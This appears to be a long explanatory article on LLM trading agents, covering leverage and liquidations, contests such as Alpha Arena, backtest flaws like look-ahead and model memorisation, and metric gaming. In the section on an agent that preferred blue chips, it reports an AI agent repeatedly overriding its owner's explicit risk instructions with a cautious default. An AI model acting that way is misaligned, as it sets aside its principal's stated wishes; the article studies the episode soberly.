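Owners strongly influenced how much leverage their agents used. Each step up on the risk slider was associated with an extra 0.425 of leverage, and when an owner named a figure in the written strategy, the agent usually kept close to it. An agent that always uses five times leverage may therefore be following its mandate, though an owner who set that figure in a calm week may not have wanted it in a volatile one. Requiring agents to state how far the price was from liquidation did not change their position sizes.

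Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62%) came from positions that combined a price-momentum strategy with a frequency slider setting of 5. These made up only about 11% of all positions, which implies that roughly 18% of them were liquidated, compared with about 1.4% of the rest. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings were liquidated. Owners picked their own settings, so those who chose this combination may also have written more aggressive instructions. Liquidated positions accounted for 74% of all the money lost on losing trades.

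Barton and colleagues also found that owners in DX Terminal Pro whose instructions specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. They caution that the comparison was not randomised.

### Losses that remain without fees

From 8 June to 26 July, DXAP's closed positions lost $217,000 at a fee of 5.5 basis points per trade. Without fees, they would have lost $148,000, so fees account for about a third of the loss. The fee is much smaller than DX Terminal Pro's 2.3%, but an exchange charges it on the full position, so at five times leverage a round trip costs 0.55% of the money put up.

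Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with individual traders on Hyperliquid. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their 353 completed trades, while the individuals made money on 50% of their 16,009. Over a week, 15% of the agents made a profit, compared with 53% of the individuals' accounts.

Trades made on the same few days share the same market moves, and the researchers estimate that ignoring this makes the margin of error about 2.5 times too small. With a correction of that size, the nine-point gap in win rates between the agents and the individuals could be due to chance. The agents also bet on rising prices in about 78% of their trades, compared with about 60% for the individuals, so a few days of falling prices would have hurt the agents more. The sample of individuals left out accounts below $1,000, which would exclude many of those who had already lost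 nearly everything.

The longer record gives better reason to doubt the agents' skill. The researchers split the fleet by eight trading styles, six prompt templates and nine groups of agents, and no subgroup had a profit clearly above zero.

A more expensive model might not help. The researchers gave three advanced models the same 416 recorded situations from the fleet and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. The test cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus (about 2 cents per decision) and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 (about 49 cents). An agent that decides every 15 minutes would spend about $1.90 a day with the first model and $47 with the second, enough to use up a $10,000 account in about seven months.

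### Gains that the agents did not keep

Of the 6,400 positions, 43.2% were up at least 3% at some point within 24 hours of entry. Of those, 49.3% closed at a loss and only 13.3% kept at least half of their best gain. Barton and colleagues see this as one of the fleet's main weaknesses.

The first number is a poor measure of the agents' ability to find good trades. A randomly moving price that reaches +3% is equally likely to finish the day above or below that level, so the chance of reaching +3% is twice the chance of finishing above it. At 4% daily volatility, near the middle of the fleet's range, the chance of reaching +3% is about 45%, very close to what the agents achieved.

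The second number is harder to explain by chance. If the agents had held every position for 24 hours, only about 15% of those that reached +3% should have ended at a loss. Some agents may have held a winning position until the gain was gone, and others may have sold at a loss before the price rose. The median position in the August sample lasted only about two hours, so if the researchers counted price moves over the full 24 hours regardless of when a position closed, many of the missed gains came after the agent had sold.

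A take-profit order at +3% would help only with the positions that agents held too long. Barton and colleagues tried 16 exit rules on the fleet's trades. Most improved the results, but none made the fleet profitable.

### Alpha Arena and other contests

Agents also trade real money in public competitions, the best known of which is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Its second round began in November 2025 with $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). Eight models traded American technology stocks for two weeks in four contests, and each model started each contest with $10,000. The contests were a baseline with news and market data, one with instructions to protect capital, one in which the models saw their rivals' results, and one that required high leverage on every trade.

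Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the models lost about a third of the money overall and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result, making 158 trades in the contest with visible rivals. Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. If each trade had cost two basis points of the account, Grok would have paid about 3% in costs and Qwen about 25%. Their actual costs also depended on the size of each trade, and comparing two models isn't enough to show that trading less leads to better results. Part of the overall loss came from the contest that forced the models to use high leverage.

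The first round, held earlier that autumn, shows how quickly a ranking can change. Six models each traded $10,000 in cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. By 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated random trading with similar leverage and frequency and found that it did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. If a single random trader has that chance, at least one of six independent random traders would do as well as the best model almost half the time.

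DeepSeek's balance had fallen to $10,489 by the end of the round, according to ForkLog. Four of the six models lost money. OpenAI's model lost the most, 63% according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, or 59% based on ForkLog's balances.

Bloomberg reports that the blog Flat Circle has tracked 11 such arenas. At least one model made money in every arena, but the median model did so in only two. A profitable model in every arena is roughly what luck would produce. Even if each of eight independent entrants had a 19% chance of a profit, the rate in Alpha Arena's second round, at least one would make money 81% of the time. The median result is more informative, but it doesn't confirm Bloomberg's suggestion that most models trailed the market, since a model can lose money and still beat a falling market.

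Two weeks is also very little time to detect skill. At 4% daily volatility, the return on an unleveraged position has a standard deviation of about 15% over 14 days. A trader with an excellent edge of 0.1% a day would gain an average of 1.4% in that time, far too little to distinguish from luck. Leverage doesn't make skill easier to detect, because it multiplies the edge and the noise equally.

Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that language models can't make money by themselves and need sophisticated software around them. His company is building a system for retail traders to create their own agents, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the same agents should do better inside a high-end hedge fund, with proprietary research and better execution. None of the entrants in the public contests had either advantage, so the contests can't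 test his view.

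## Why strategies that worked in tests fail when the market changes

Contests like Alpha Arena are too short to detect skill, so developers mostly rely on backtests, which replay past prices and record what a strategy would have earned. A strategy can do well in a backtest and then disappoint its investors for four different reasons:

- The developer tried many strategies and kept the luckiest one.
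- The test used information that did not exist yet at the time of the simulated trade (look-ahead).
- A language model remembered the test period from its training text.
- The strategy did work, but prices then began to behave differently.

Only the last of these failures is caused by a change in the market. The other strategies would have failed even if the market had stayed the same.

### The best of 100 strategies without skill

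Backtests usually report an annualized Sharpe ratio, which is return above cash divided by volatility. For daily returns, the ratio is multiplied by √252 because a year has about 252 trading days. A strategy without skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over a test of T years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. If 100 independent strategies without skill are tested for one year, the chance that all their measured ratios are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The highest of the 100 ratios therefore has a median of 2.46 and an expected value of 2.51.

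| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one-year test | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five-year test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 |

In the year after the test, the winner's expected ratio is zero again. To its investors this looks as if the market had changed.

In practice the strategies are often variants of one idea, which weakens the effect. If every pair of the 100 strategies had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best would be 1.77, about the same as for 16 independent strategies.

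Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. They first estimate S₀, the ratio that the best of all the trials would reach by luck, and then calculate how confidently the chosen strategy's ratio S exceeds it:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[ (S − S₀)√(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4) ]

Here S and S₀ are daily ratios, n is the number of days, g₃ is the skewness of the returns and g₄ is their kurtosis (3 for a normal distribution). For a strategy with a positive ratio, occasional large losses increase the denominator, which lowers confidence that its results were not due to luck.

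The deflated Sharpe ratio measures how confident an investor can be that a strategy's test result wasn't luck, given how many strategies the developer tried. If returns are normal, a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3 over one year scores 99.9% if the developer tried nothing else, but 68% if it was the best of 100 independent trials. With 100 trials, the yearly Sharpe ratio would have to be about 4.2 to reach 95%.

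The correction works only if the developer kept a record of the failures. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found none that had applied this or any similar correction. FinMem, a well-known design, used the risk setting that earned the most during the test itself.

Even rerunning the same agent gives a developer different results to choose from. Wang reports that in rta-bench-1, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Publishing the better of two such runs would raise the expected result by about 2.6 points.

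### News that came out after the close

Suppose a company publishes its results at 16:05 New York time, five minutes after the stock market closes. A database that matches headlines to prices by calendar date puts the news in the same row as the 16:00 closing price. In the backtest, the strategy then buys at a price the market set before the news was out.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule on the 2026 data. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. The table shows the rule's average profit per trade in basis points.

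| How the test matches news and prices | All trades | Headlines published after the close |
|---|---|---|
| By calendar date, trading from close to close | +32.0 | +103.0 |
| By publication time, trading from the next open | −6.7 | −8.3 |

The calendar-date version had 178 late headlines and 444 trades. If each late headline led to one trade, the other 266 trades lost about 15 basis points each, so the whole profit came from trades at prices that were no longer available.

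The two versions differ both in when the rule receives the news and in the price at which it trades. In another experiment, Wang separated these differences by giving agents the evening's headlines too early but still making them trade at the next open. The early headlines changed returns by −1.4 points, with an interval from −4.4 to +1.9, so early news apparently helped little when agents couldn't also trade at the earlier price.

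Researchers can check a backtest for leaks of future data by replacing all data after a chosen day with random data. If anything the agent received up to that day changes, there is a leak. When Wang planted leaks, this check missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs because the agents made no decisions on the chosen days. When the check used days on which the agents did make decisions, it caught all 48.

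The choice of stocks can leak information too. Wang's 56 companies are among the largest today, and a portfolio split equally among them returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY. According to Xu and colleagues, another design, FinCon, drew its stocks from companies with more than 800 news articles over its training and test periods combined. An investor at the start of the test could not have known which companies would qualify.

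### What a model remembers

Filtering the data by date doesn't remove what the model learned in training. A language model's training text ends at a date called its training cutoff, and most long backtests cover years before that date.

Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.55. For the 2022 periods, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small Llama model.

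A model can memorize a period without using that memory to trade, though. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna to make forecasts from market data, adding the companies' real names did not improve the forecasts.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the profits reported for earlier agents came from what the underlying model remembered from its training data. They ran five agent designs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023, and had them trade the Nasdaq-100 stocks in one period before the cutoff and one after it. The market rose by similar amounts in both, 13.8% in the middle two quarters of 2021 and 13.4% in the second half of 2024. In the later period, the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

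Two periods with similar market returns can differ in many ways, such as which stocks rose and how smoothly. Xu and colleagues argue that no such comparison can by itself show that memory caused a decline after the cutoff. *Profit Mirage* also reports conflicting results. It claims that almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff, but in its own test from July 2024 to June 2025, three designs beat buy-and-hold on all six assets. One of the three, HedgeAgents, is earlier work by the same team.

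In more direct experiments, the researchers altered or removed inputs such as earnings news and price histories, and found that the agents kept 69% to 82% of their predictions. That is suspicious, but some changes to the inputs shouldn't affect a prediction, and the study doesn't estimate how many predictions should have changed.

The researchers also trained two small models on market data from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on dates within that data rose from 52% to 72% for one and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data not used in training, it fell by about a fifth. Because only the training changed, this is good evidence that memorization can inflate test results, but it doesn't show how much memorization inflated the published agents' returns.

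### Hiding the names

A test can use the years before the cutoff if it replaces names and dates with codes, as Wang's blind runs did. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does the same in KTD-Fin, a benchmark built on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large mainland Chinese stocks. The agents see only prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them. As a check, the researchers asked ten models to identify the stock and date behind 200 samples. The best model got both right in only 1.5% of cases, even with five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days for the date.

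One study tested a single model, Step-3.5-Flash, with real company names and with codes in their place. With real names, the model's stated reasons included facts that weren't in the data, such as that Kweichow Moutai is a leading liquor maker. With codes, it wrote only about recent returns and volatility. Its returns hardly changed. When it could research stocks freely, its median return was −2.1% with names and −1.8% with codes. This agrees with Wang's finding that names affect behaviour more than they improve results.

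Ten models then traded the disguised market from January 2024 to April 2026, when the index gained 36.9%. Five of them beat it, led by Qwen3.6-Plus with 85.3%. The researchers split each day's return into a part common to all stocks, a part due to nine style characteristics such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder, which they treat as stock selection. Here are the contributions for some of the models, in percentage points:

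| Model | Common to all stocks | Style | Stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

Nine of the ten had a negative selection result. The disguise makes it unlikely that the profits came from memory, but a large part came from investment styles that happened to do well and could stop being profitable.

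The four agents that were worst at selection also traded the most, turning over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year. At KTD-Fin's fees, 100 turnovers would cost 10% to 20% a year, depending on whether the count includes both purchases and sales. The breakdown doesn't list costs separately, so fees may account for some of what looks like bad selection.

### Twenty years instead of six months

FinMem's developers tested the trading agent on five stocks over six months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests FinMem and a similar agent, FinAgent, over 2004 to 2024, using a framework called FINSABER. Its stocks are drawn from the companies in the S&P 500 at each date, including those later delisted.

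The first reruns of FinMem covered its original test period, October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's published return on Tesla for that period was 61.8%. The rerun with GPT-4o earned 5.3%, and the one with the smaller GPT-4o-mini earned 19.9%. Both reruns still beat holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%, but on Microsoft both did worse than holding the stock.

Over the longer period and the wider selection of stocks, neither design did as well as holding the same stocks. The table shows average Sharpe ratios for randomly chosen stocks and for recent winners. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its past values.

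| Stocks | Buy and hold | ARIMA | Best reinforcement learner | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| Recent winners | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

FINSABER does not remove the models' memory of the years tested. That memory should have helped the language-model agents, so their poor results are more convincing. FinAgent earned 14.0% per year, against 9.9% for holding the recent winners, but its estimated alpha of 6.6% could easily have been due to chance.

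The researchers also sorted the years by the S&P 500's return. In years when it gained at least 20%, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, FinAgent 0.12 and FinMem −0.19. In years when it lost at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97, respectively. The researchers conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

Wang's results fit the first half of that conclusion but not the second, because Wang's agents lost less than the market in 2022. The bear-market figures probably come from 2008 alone, since the index fell 19.95% between its first and last closes of 2022, just short of the bear-market threshold.

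Few studies test agents in more than one kind of market. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and could measure the longest continuous test in ten of them. In eight of those ten, it was shorter than a year. Between four and six of the 18 reported separate results for different market periods (the review's text and table disagree). None fully documented the timing of its information, what its models might have memorized, its choice of stocks or its trading costs. The reviewers picked the papers by hand, so these counts don't describe the whole field, and poor documentation doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

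### When prices start to behave differently

A strategy can pass a test with none of these flaws and still fail. For example, a rule might bet that yesterday's price move will continue, with a position equal to yesterday's return divided by the daily volatility σ. If ρ is the correlation between one day's return and the next day's, the rule earns ρσ per day on average. With ρ at 0.05 and σ at 2%, it earns 0.1% a day before costs, for an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 0.8.

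If ρ changes to −0.05, the same rule loses 0.1% a day on average. Because its daily results vary by about 2%, the change in its average takes roughly 400 trading days to reach two standard errors. An agent can therefore carry out its strategy perfectly for more than a year and a half after the strategy has stopped working. Similarly, a market maker with an outdated volatility estimate keeps quoting spreads that are too narrow.

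The market can change for outside reasons, such as a rise in interest rates, or because the strategy itself becomes popular. If many traders buy after a price rise, they push the price up sooner and leave less of a move for the next day. They also hold the same positions, which becomes dangerous when some have to sell.

### August 2007

Strategies used by quantitative hedge funds failed when the market changed in the second week of August 2007. The funds used statistical models to choose stocks to buy and others to bet against, in roughly equal amounts, so that the effects of a rise or fall in the whole market would mostly cancel out. Khandani and Lo reconstructed the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) by simulating a simple strategy of this type, which buys the previous day's losing stocks and bets against the winners.

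The strategy's average daily return before costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Competition is one likely reason. Funds had to borrow more to keep earning the same return on their investors' money, so by 2007 many held similar positions with high leverage.

Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds then had to close such positions quickly, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Closing them meant selling stocks that other quantitative funds owned and buying back stocks that those funds had bet against, which moved prices against the other funds. Their losses forced them to cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction.

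The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. On Friday it gained 5.92%. A fund with four times those positions would have lost about 25% by Thursday evening. Keeping its positions at that multiple through Friday would have reduced the loss to about 7%, but a fund that had to close them on Thursday would have missed Friday's gain.

The S&P 500 ended the week higher than it began, so a fund watching only the index would have had little warning. Khandani and Lo inferred the forced sale from the pattern of returns, because they had no records of the funds' trades. The quick rebound supports their inference, because prices that fall through forced selling tend to recover once the selling stops, whereas bad news about the companies would have had a lasting effect.

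A backtest of a single fund could not have revealed this risk, because other traders don't react to the fund's trades in a replay of past data. A backtest of a single agent also can't reveal this risk when other agents use the same language model. Xu and colleagues cite the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The Board lists common models and data as a possible source of correlated trading, and customisation as a possible remedy.

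### Whether agents can adapt

An agent that keeps learning could in principle notice that its strategy has stopped working. But rewards in trading are mostly noise, which makes learning hard even in a market that never changes. A reinforcement learner typically updates its estimate of what an action earns like this:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (latest reward − old estimate)

The learning rate, a, determines how much weight the latest reward gets. Suppose the agent is estimating the return of the rule that earns 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 2%. Even after a long time in a stable market, its estimate fluctuates around 0.1% with a standard deviation of 2% × √(a/(2 − a)). The table shows how often these fluctuations make the estimate negative, and how long the average estimate takes to turn negative once the rule starts losing 0.1% a day.

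| Learning rate | Share of the time a good rule looks bad | Trading days to recognise the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 24% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 693 |

An agent that adapts within days is wrong almost half the time in a stable market, while one that is reliable in a stable market needs nearly three years to adapt. More informative inputs would improve this trade-off, but no choice of learning rate removes it. If the agent updates its estimate only when it trades, it may also stop using a good rule after a few unlucky losses and then get no new rewards that could correct the mistake. Developers deal with this by making the agent occasionally try random actions, which costs money.

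FINSABER shows how little such training can add. In the test from October 2022 to April 2023, two of the four learning algorithms earned almost exactly what holding the stock earned. On Netflix both returned 42.9%, against 43.1% for holding it, and on Amazon both lost 13.2%, against 13.3%. They had evidently learned to buy the stock and hold it. Over the twenty years, all four had lower Sharpe ratios than buying and holding, both on randomly chosen stocks and on recent winners.

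Regular retraining is another option, but it did not keep Xu and Brini's liquidity-providing agent ahead of a fixed schedule.

In FactFin, a system built by Li, Zeng and colleagues, the language model writes the code for a trading strategy instead of choosing trades. A search procedure then generates variants of the code and keeps those that do well on past data. Finally, the system alters the data and penalises strategies whose predictions stay the same, on the theory that these rely on memory.

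From July 2024 to June 2025, after GPT-4o's cutoff, FactFin returned 36.7% on Apple, which fell 3.4%, and 165% on Tesla, which rose 57.9%. It beat all nine competing systems on all six assets. Without the last step, it returned 28.1% on Apple and 130.9% on Tesla. These results are excellent, but they come from the system's developers, on six assets they chose, in a single year when five of the six rose. A strategy can also score well on the penalty by reacting to noise, because the penalty measures only whether predictions change, not whether they change for a good reason.

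Models have sometimes held up without any adaptation. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 conventional forecasting models on data up to 2022, chose their settings on 2023, and ran them on the same 2024–2026 market as the language models. Of the eight whose results they highlight, six beat the index, and the best returned 86.6% with a drawdown of only 7.4% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.02. In a test of that length, luck alone would put the best Sharpe ratio among 18 independent models about 1.2 above their average, so the top model's lead is weak evidence that it will do best next.

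## When the agent's goal differs from what the investor wants

A strategy can keep earning money in a new market and still be wrong for the person whose money it uses. Suppose an investor gives an agent $100,000. She wants the money to grow, but next year she will need $30,000 of it for a deposit on a flat. Her wishes can get lost or altered at every step before an order reaches the market:

| Step | In this case | What gets lost or altered |
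|---|---|---|
| What she wants | Growth, with $30,000 safe for next year | She hasn't worked out how big a loss she could accept |
| What she states | "Grow my savings at moderate risk" | The deposit |
| What the provider adds | A prompt that asks for a decision every day | She never asked for frequent trading |
| What the agent infers | "Moderate" means 60% in stocks | The figure comes from training text, not from her |
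| What developers score it on | Monthly return | Whether she can pay the deposit |

Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, study this chain where a human manager stands between the client and the AI. The manager works for the client and also instructs the AI, which makes this a case of nested delegation. They judge each choice by the objective that client and manager agreed on, and split any shortfall into three parts:

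total loss = disclosure loss + translation loss + execution loss

If the best possible choice is worth 100, the best choice given what the client disclosed might be worth 90, and the best choice under the manager's instructions might be worth 85. An AI that picks the option worth 85 has an execution loss of zero, but the total loss is 15. Testing whether the AI follows its instructions would not reveal any of that loss.

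In one example, an entrepreneur has €4 million to invest and a payment due within a year. If the payment is €0.2 million, the best of three portfolios keeps €1.2 million in liquid assets. If it is €1.8 million, only the portfolio with €2 million in liquid assets is adequate. If she doesn't tell the AI the amount, it has the same information in both cases, so it can't choose correctly in both, however intelligent it is.

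The researchers then simulated eight cases, combining four invented clients with two versions of each client's debts, and used an optimiser that followed its instructions perfectly. When they left out the debts, two of the eight recommendations left the client short of liquid assets. When they left out the manager's costs and available hours, two recommendations needed more staff time than the manager had. When they lowered the weight on the client's interests to 0.35, four recommendations changed, but all four still satisfied every fixed constraint, so a compliance check would have passed them.

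Even a correctly transmitted weight can give the client less priority than it appears to, because its effect depends on the units in which outcomes are measured. In one case the client's outcome had a weight of 0.85 and the manager's 0.15, but the formula measured the client's outcome in units of 10% of her wealth and the manager's in units of 1% of her wealth. A euro for the manager therefore counted as much as 10 × 0.15/0.85 = 1.76 euros for the client. Compared with the client's best option, the service the optimiser chose was €2,264 worse for her and earned the manager €10,381 more.

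When a language model received complete rules and could ask for missing facts, it made the right decision in all 32 test situations with each of three wordings of the instructions. The content of the instructions mattered more than the wording. Because Kurz and colleagues invented the clients, preferences and costs, their counts show how such errors work but not how common they are. Three of the seven authors work at the institute that publishes the journal.

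### Stated and demonstrated preferences

"Moderate risk" is especially hard to translate into a portfolio. If an investor holds a share w of her money in stocks, which are expected to earn μ more than cash with volatility σ, a common way to value the portfolio is wμ − ½γw²σ². Here γ is her aversion to risk. The value is highest when

w = μ/(γσ²)

When an investor's risk aversion (γ) is 1, the best leverage is the one that maximises long-run growth. Investors with a γ of 2, 4 or 8 might all call themselves moderate. But if stocks earn 5% a year more than cash with a volatility of 16%, the best share to hold in stocks is 98% with a γ of 2, 49% with a γ of 4 and 24% with a γ of 8.

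Few people know their γ, but an agent could try to infer it from their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether this works better than written instructions. In their experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still on the screen, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new pairs.

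One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's first 13 choices and another received her instructions. Both tried to predict the new choices. Participants' bonuses could depend on either copy's decisions, so they had a reason to make their choices and write their instructions carefully.

| What the predictor had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
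| Two choices in easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

The gap between choices and instructions is statistically clear but small, at less than half a question out of 13. It looks larger when compared with Claude's score of 65% with no information, because the instructions added six points and the choices added nine. Two choices in more difficult pairs helped as much as the written instructions.

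The descriptions Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves, so the difficulty was mostly in how people wrote rather than in using words at all. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, and the participants' averaged 239. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but GPT's descriptions did no better than the participants' own.

Some preferences don't fit a single γ. A person might prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but also prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under standard theory her preference shouldn't change. Each additional pattern of this kind in a participant's choices lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices. Among participants for whom one method worked better, only 56% picked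 it for their agent, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Models also differ in what they do when an investor's written instructions conflict with the investor's choices. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. An investor could therefore give two agents the same information and get different trades.

These were lotteries with known probabilities and small stakes, so the results may not carry over to markets. Ellis and Huang also count an agent as successful when it predicts what the participant chose. If an investor sells in every panic and regrets it, an agent that learns from her trading history would learn to sell in panics too.

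### An agent that preferred blue chips

Jake Nesler, the software engineer whose Claude agent traded a simulated account, spent two and a half weeks teaching it how he thought about risk, entry signals and position sizes. But it kept returning to blue chips (shares in large, established companies), according to the Los Angeles Times. He had to override it repeatedly to get the riskier trades he wanted. The newspaper attributes this to language models absorbing conventional financial advice from their training text and falling back on it.

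The story shows that an agent can keep a default after its owner has explained at length what he wants. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that training text caused it. Nesler's instructions may have sounded more cautious than he intended, or the model may have favoured large companies because it found more news about them. A proper test would keep the software and market data fixed and vary only the model and the stated appetite for risk.

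Other evidence is mixed on whether agents are cautious by default. Wang's agents kept about half their money in cash without being told to. But the typical position in DXRG's perpetual-futures fleet had five times leverage, and agents used more when owners raised the risk setting.

The agent's caution was a problem for Nesler because he had asked for risk, though it helped him at least once. In its first week, the agent decided not to buy Nvidia shares after their price jumped, which avoided an estimated $10,000 loss. If a customer writes only "invest my savings", buying shares in large companies may be a reasonable guess at what they want.

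### A good score from a losing strategy

Developers train agents, or choose between them, by a score such as profit, the share of winning trades or the Sharpe ratio. Suppose an agent gains 1% in most months but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. Its expected return is

0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60% = −0.22% a month

An agent has a 78% chance (0.98¹²) of going a year without a losing month, and in such a year the account gains 12.7%. About half of these agents would go 34 months without a loss. By that point the account would have grown by 40%, but a 60% loss would then leave the owner with 56% of her original money.

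In a year without a loss, these agents' monthly returns barely vary, so their measured Sharpe ratio is very high, even though the true annual ratio is about −0.09. Suppose a broker tests ten of them alongside ten ordinary agents that earn 0.5% a month on average with a standard deviation of 3%. After a year, about eight of the first ten will have had no losses, and they will probably have the eight highest measured Sharpe ratios.

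An agent can produce such a record with ordinary trades. Suppose it buys an asset whose price moves at random and sells when the price is either up 1% or down 60%. On average, it will win 60 trades out of 61, a win rate of 98%, but its average profit will be zero before trading costs and negative after them. This can happen without anyone intending it, as with market makers that learn to bet on rising prices.

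### What hedge funds learned about pay and scores

Hedge fund investors have faced this problem for decades. A typical fund charges 1% to 2% of its assets each year plus 20% of any profit above a benchmark. The manager shares in gains but not losses, so the performance fee works like a call option, a contract that pays out only if a price ends above a set level.

Suppose a $100 million fund can either earn 5% for certain or take an even chance of gaining 30% or losing 20%. Both choices return 5% on average. If the benchmark is zero, the performance fee is $1 million on the safe choice and averages $3 million on the gamble.

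Judging managers by their Sharpe ratios creates a different problem, because the ratio treats unusually good returns as risk. Returns of 2%, 2%, 2% and 10% have a ratio of 1.15. Cutting the best return to 3% makes the investor poorer but raises the ratio to 5.2.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, derived the strategy with the highest possible ratio. Its return above cash in any given state of the market is

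m + c(1 − p̂/p)

Here m is the average return above cash, p is the true probability of the state, and p̂ is the probability implied by option prices. The constant c depends on m and these probabilities. Suppose a crash has a 2% chance each month but options are priced as if the chance were 4%. If m is 0.5%, the formula gives a gain of 1% in an ordinary month and a loss of 24% in a crash. Unlike the agent that risks losing 60%, this strategy makes money on average, but its record is just as misleading until a crash comes.

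Managers can get similar returns by selling options that pay out only after large price moves. Goetzmann and colleagues describe a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998, apparently in part by selling insurance against falls in American share indexes. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund. For a manager with a poor record, the best way to raise the Sharpe ratio also involves more leverage.

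In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), the same four economists show that managers can game popular measures even when trading is expensive. They propose an alternative that penalises large losses heavily. If cash earns nothing, the score for monthly returns r is

12/(1 − ρ) × ln[average of (1 + r)^(1 − ρ)]

where ρ sets the aversion to risk. With ρ at 3, a year in which the example agent loses 60% once scores the same as a steady loss of 88% over the year. But a year without a loss scores the same as a steady gain of 12.7%. The strategy has a poor average score over many agents or years, yet a developer who keeps only the top scorers after one year will still select it.

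In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) prove that a manager without skill can imitate any record of returns above a benchmark, with a calculable chance of success. To beat the benchmark by 10% with a $100 fund, he sells 110 contracts that each pay $1 if an index ends a certain day below some level. He chooses the level so that each contract sells for about 9.1 cents. The sale raises $10, which gives him $110, just enough to pay every claim.

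If the index stays above the level, the manager keeps the extra 10%; otherwise the fund has nothing left. At fair prices the chance of ruin is about 9.1% each year, so his chance of lasting ten years is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. On a $100 million fund with a 2% management fee and a 20% performance fee, he can expect to collect over $40 million over those ten years. A manager who reliably earns the extra 10% through skill would collect over $80 million.

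Foster and Young find that the usual remedies don't screen him out:

- **A high-water mark** allows a performance fee only when the fund reaches a new peak. His fund can do that every year until it collapses.
- **Delaying the bonus for ten years** still leaves him an expected $43.3 million, because the fund's apparent growth offsets the chance of ruin.
- **Requiring him to invest in the fund** doesn't change the ratio between his expected wealth and a skilled manager's.
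- **A penalty backed by a deposit** that is large enough to deter him also deters skilled managers, who could earn more by investing the deposit themselves.

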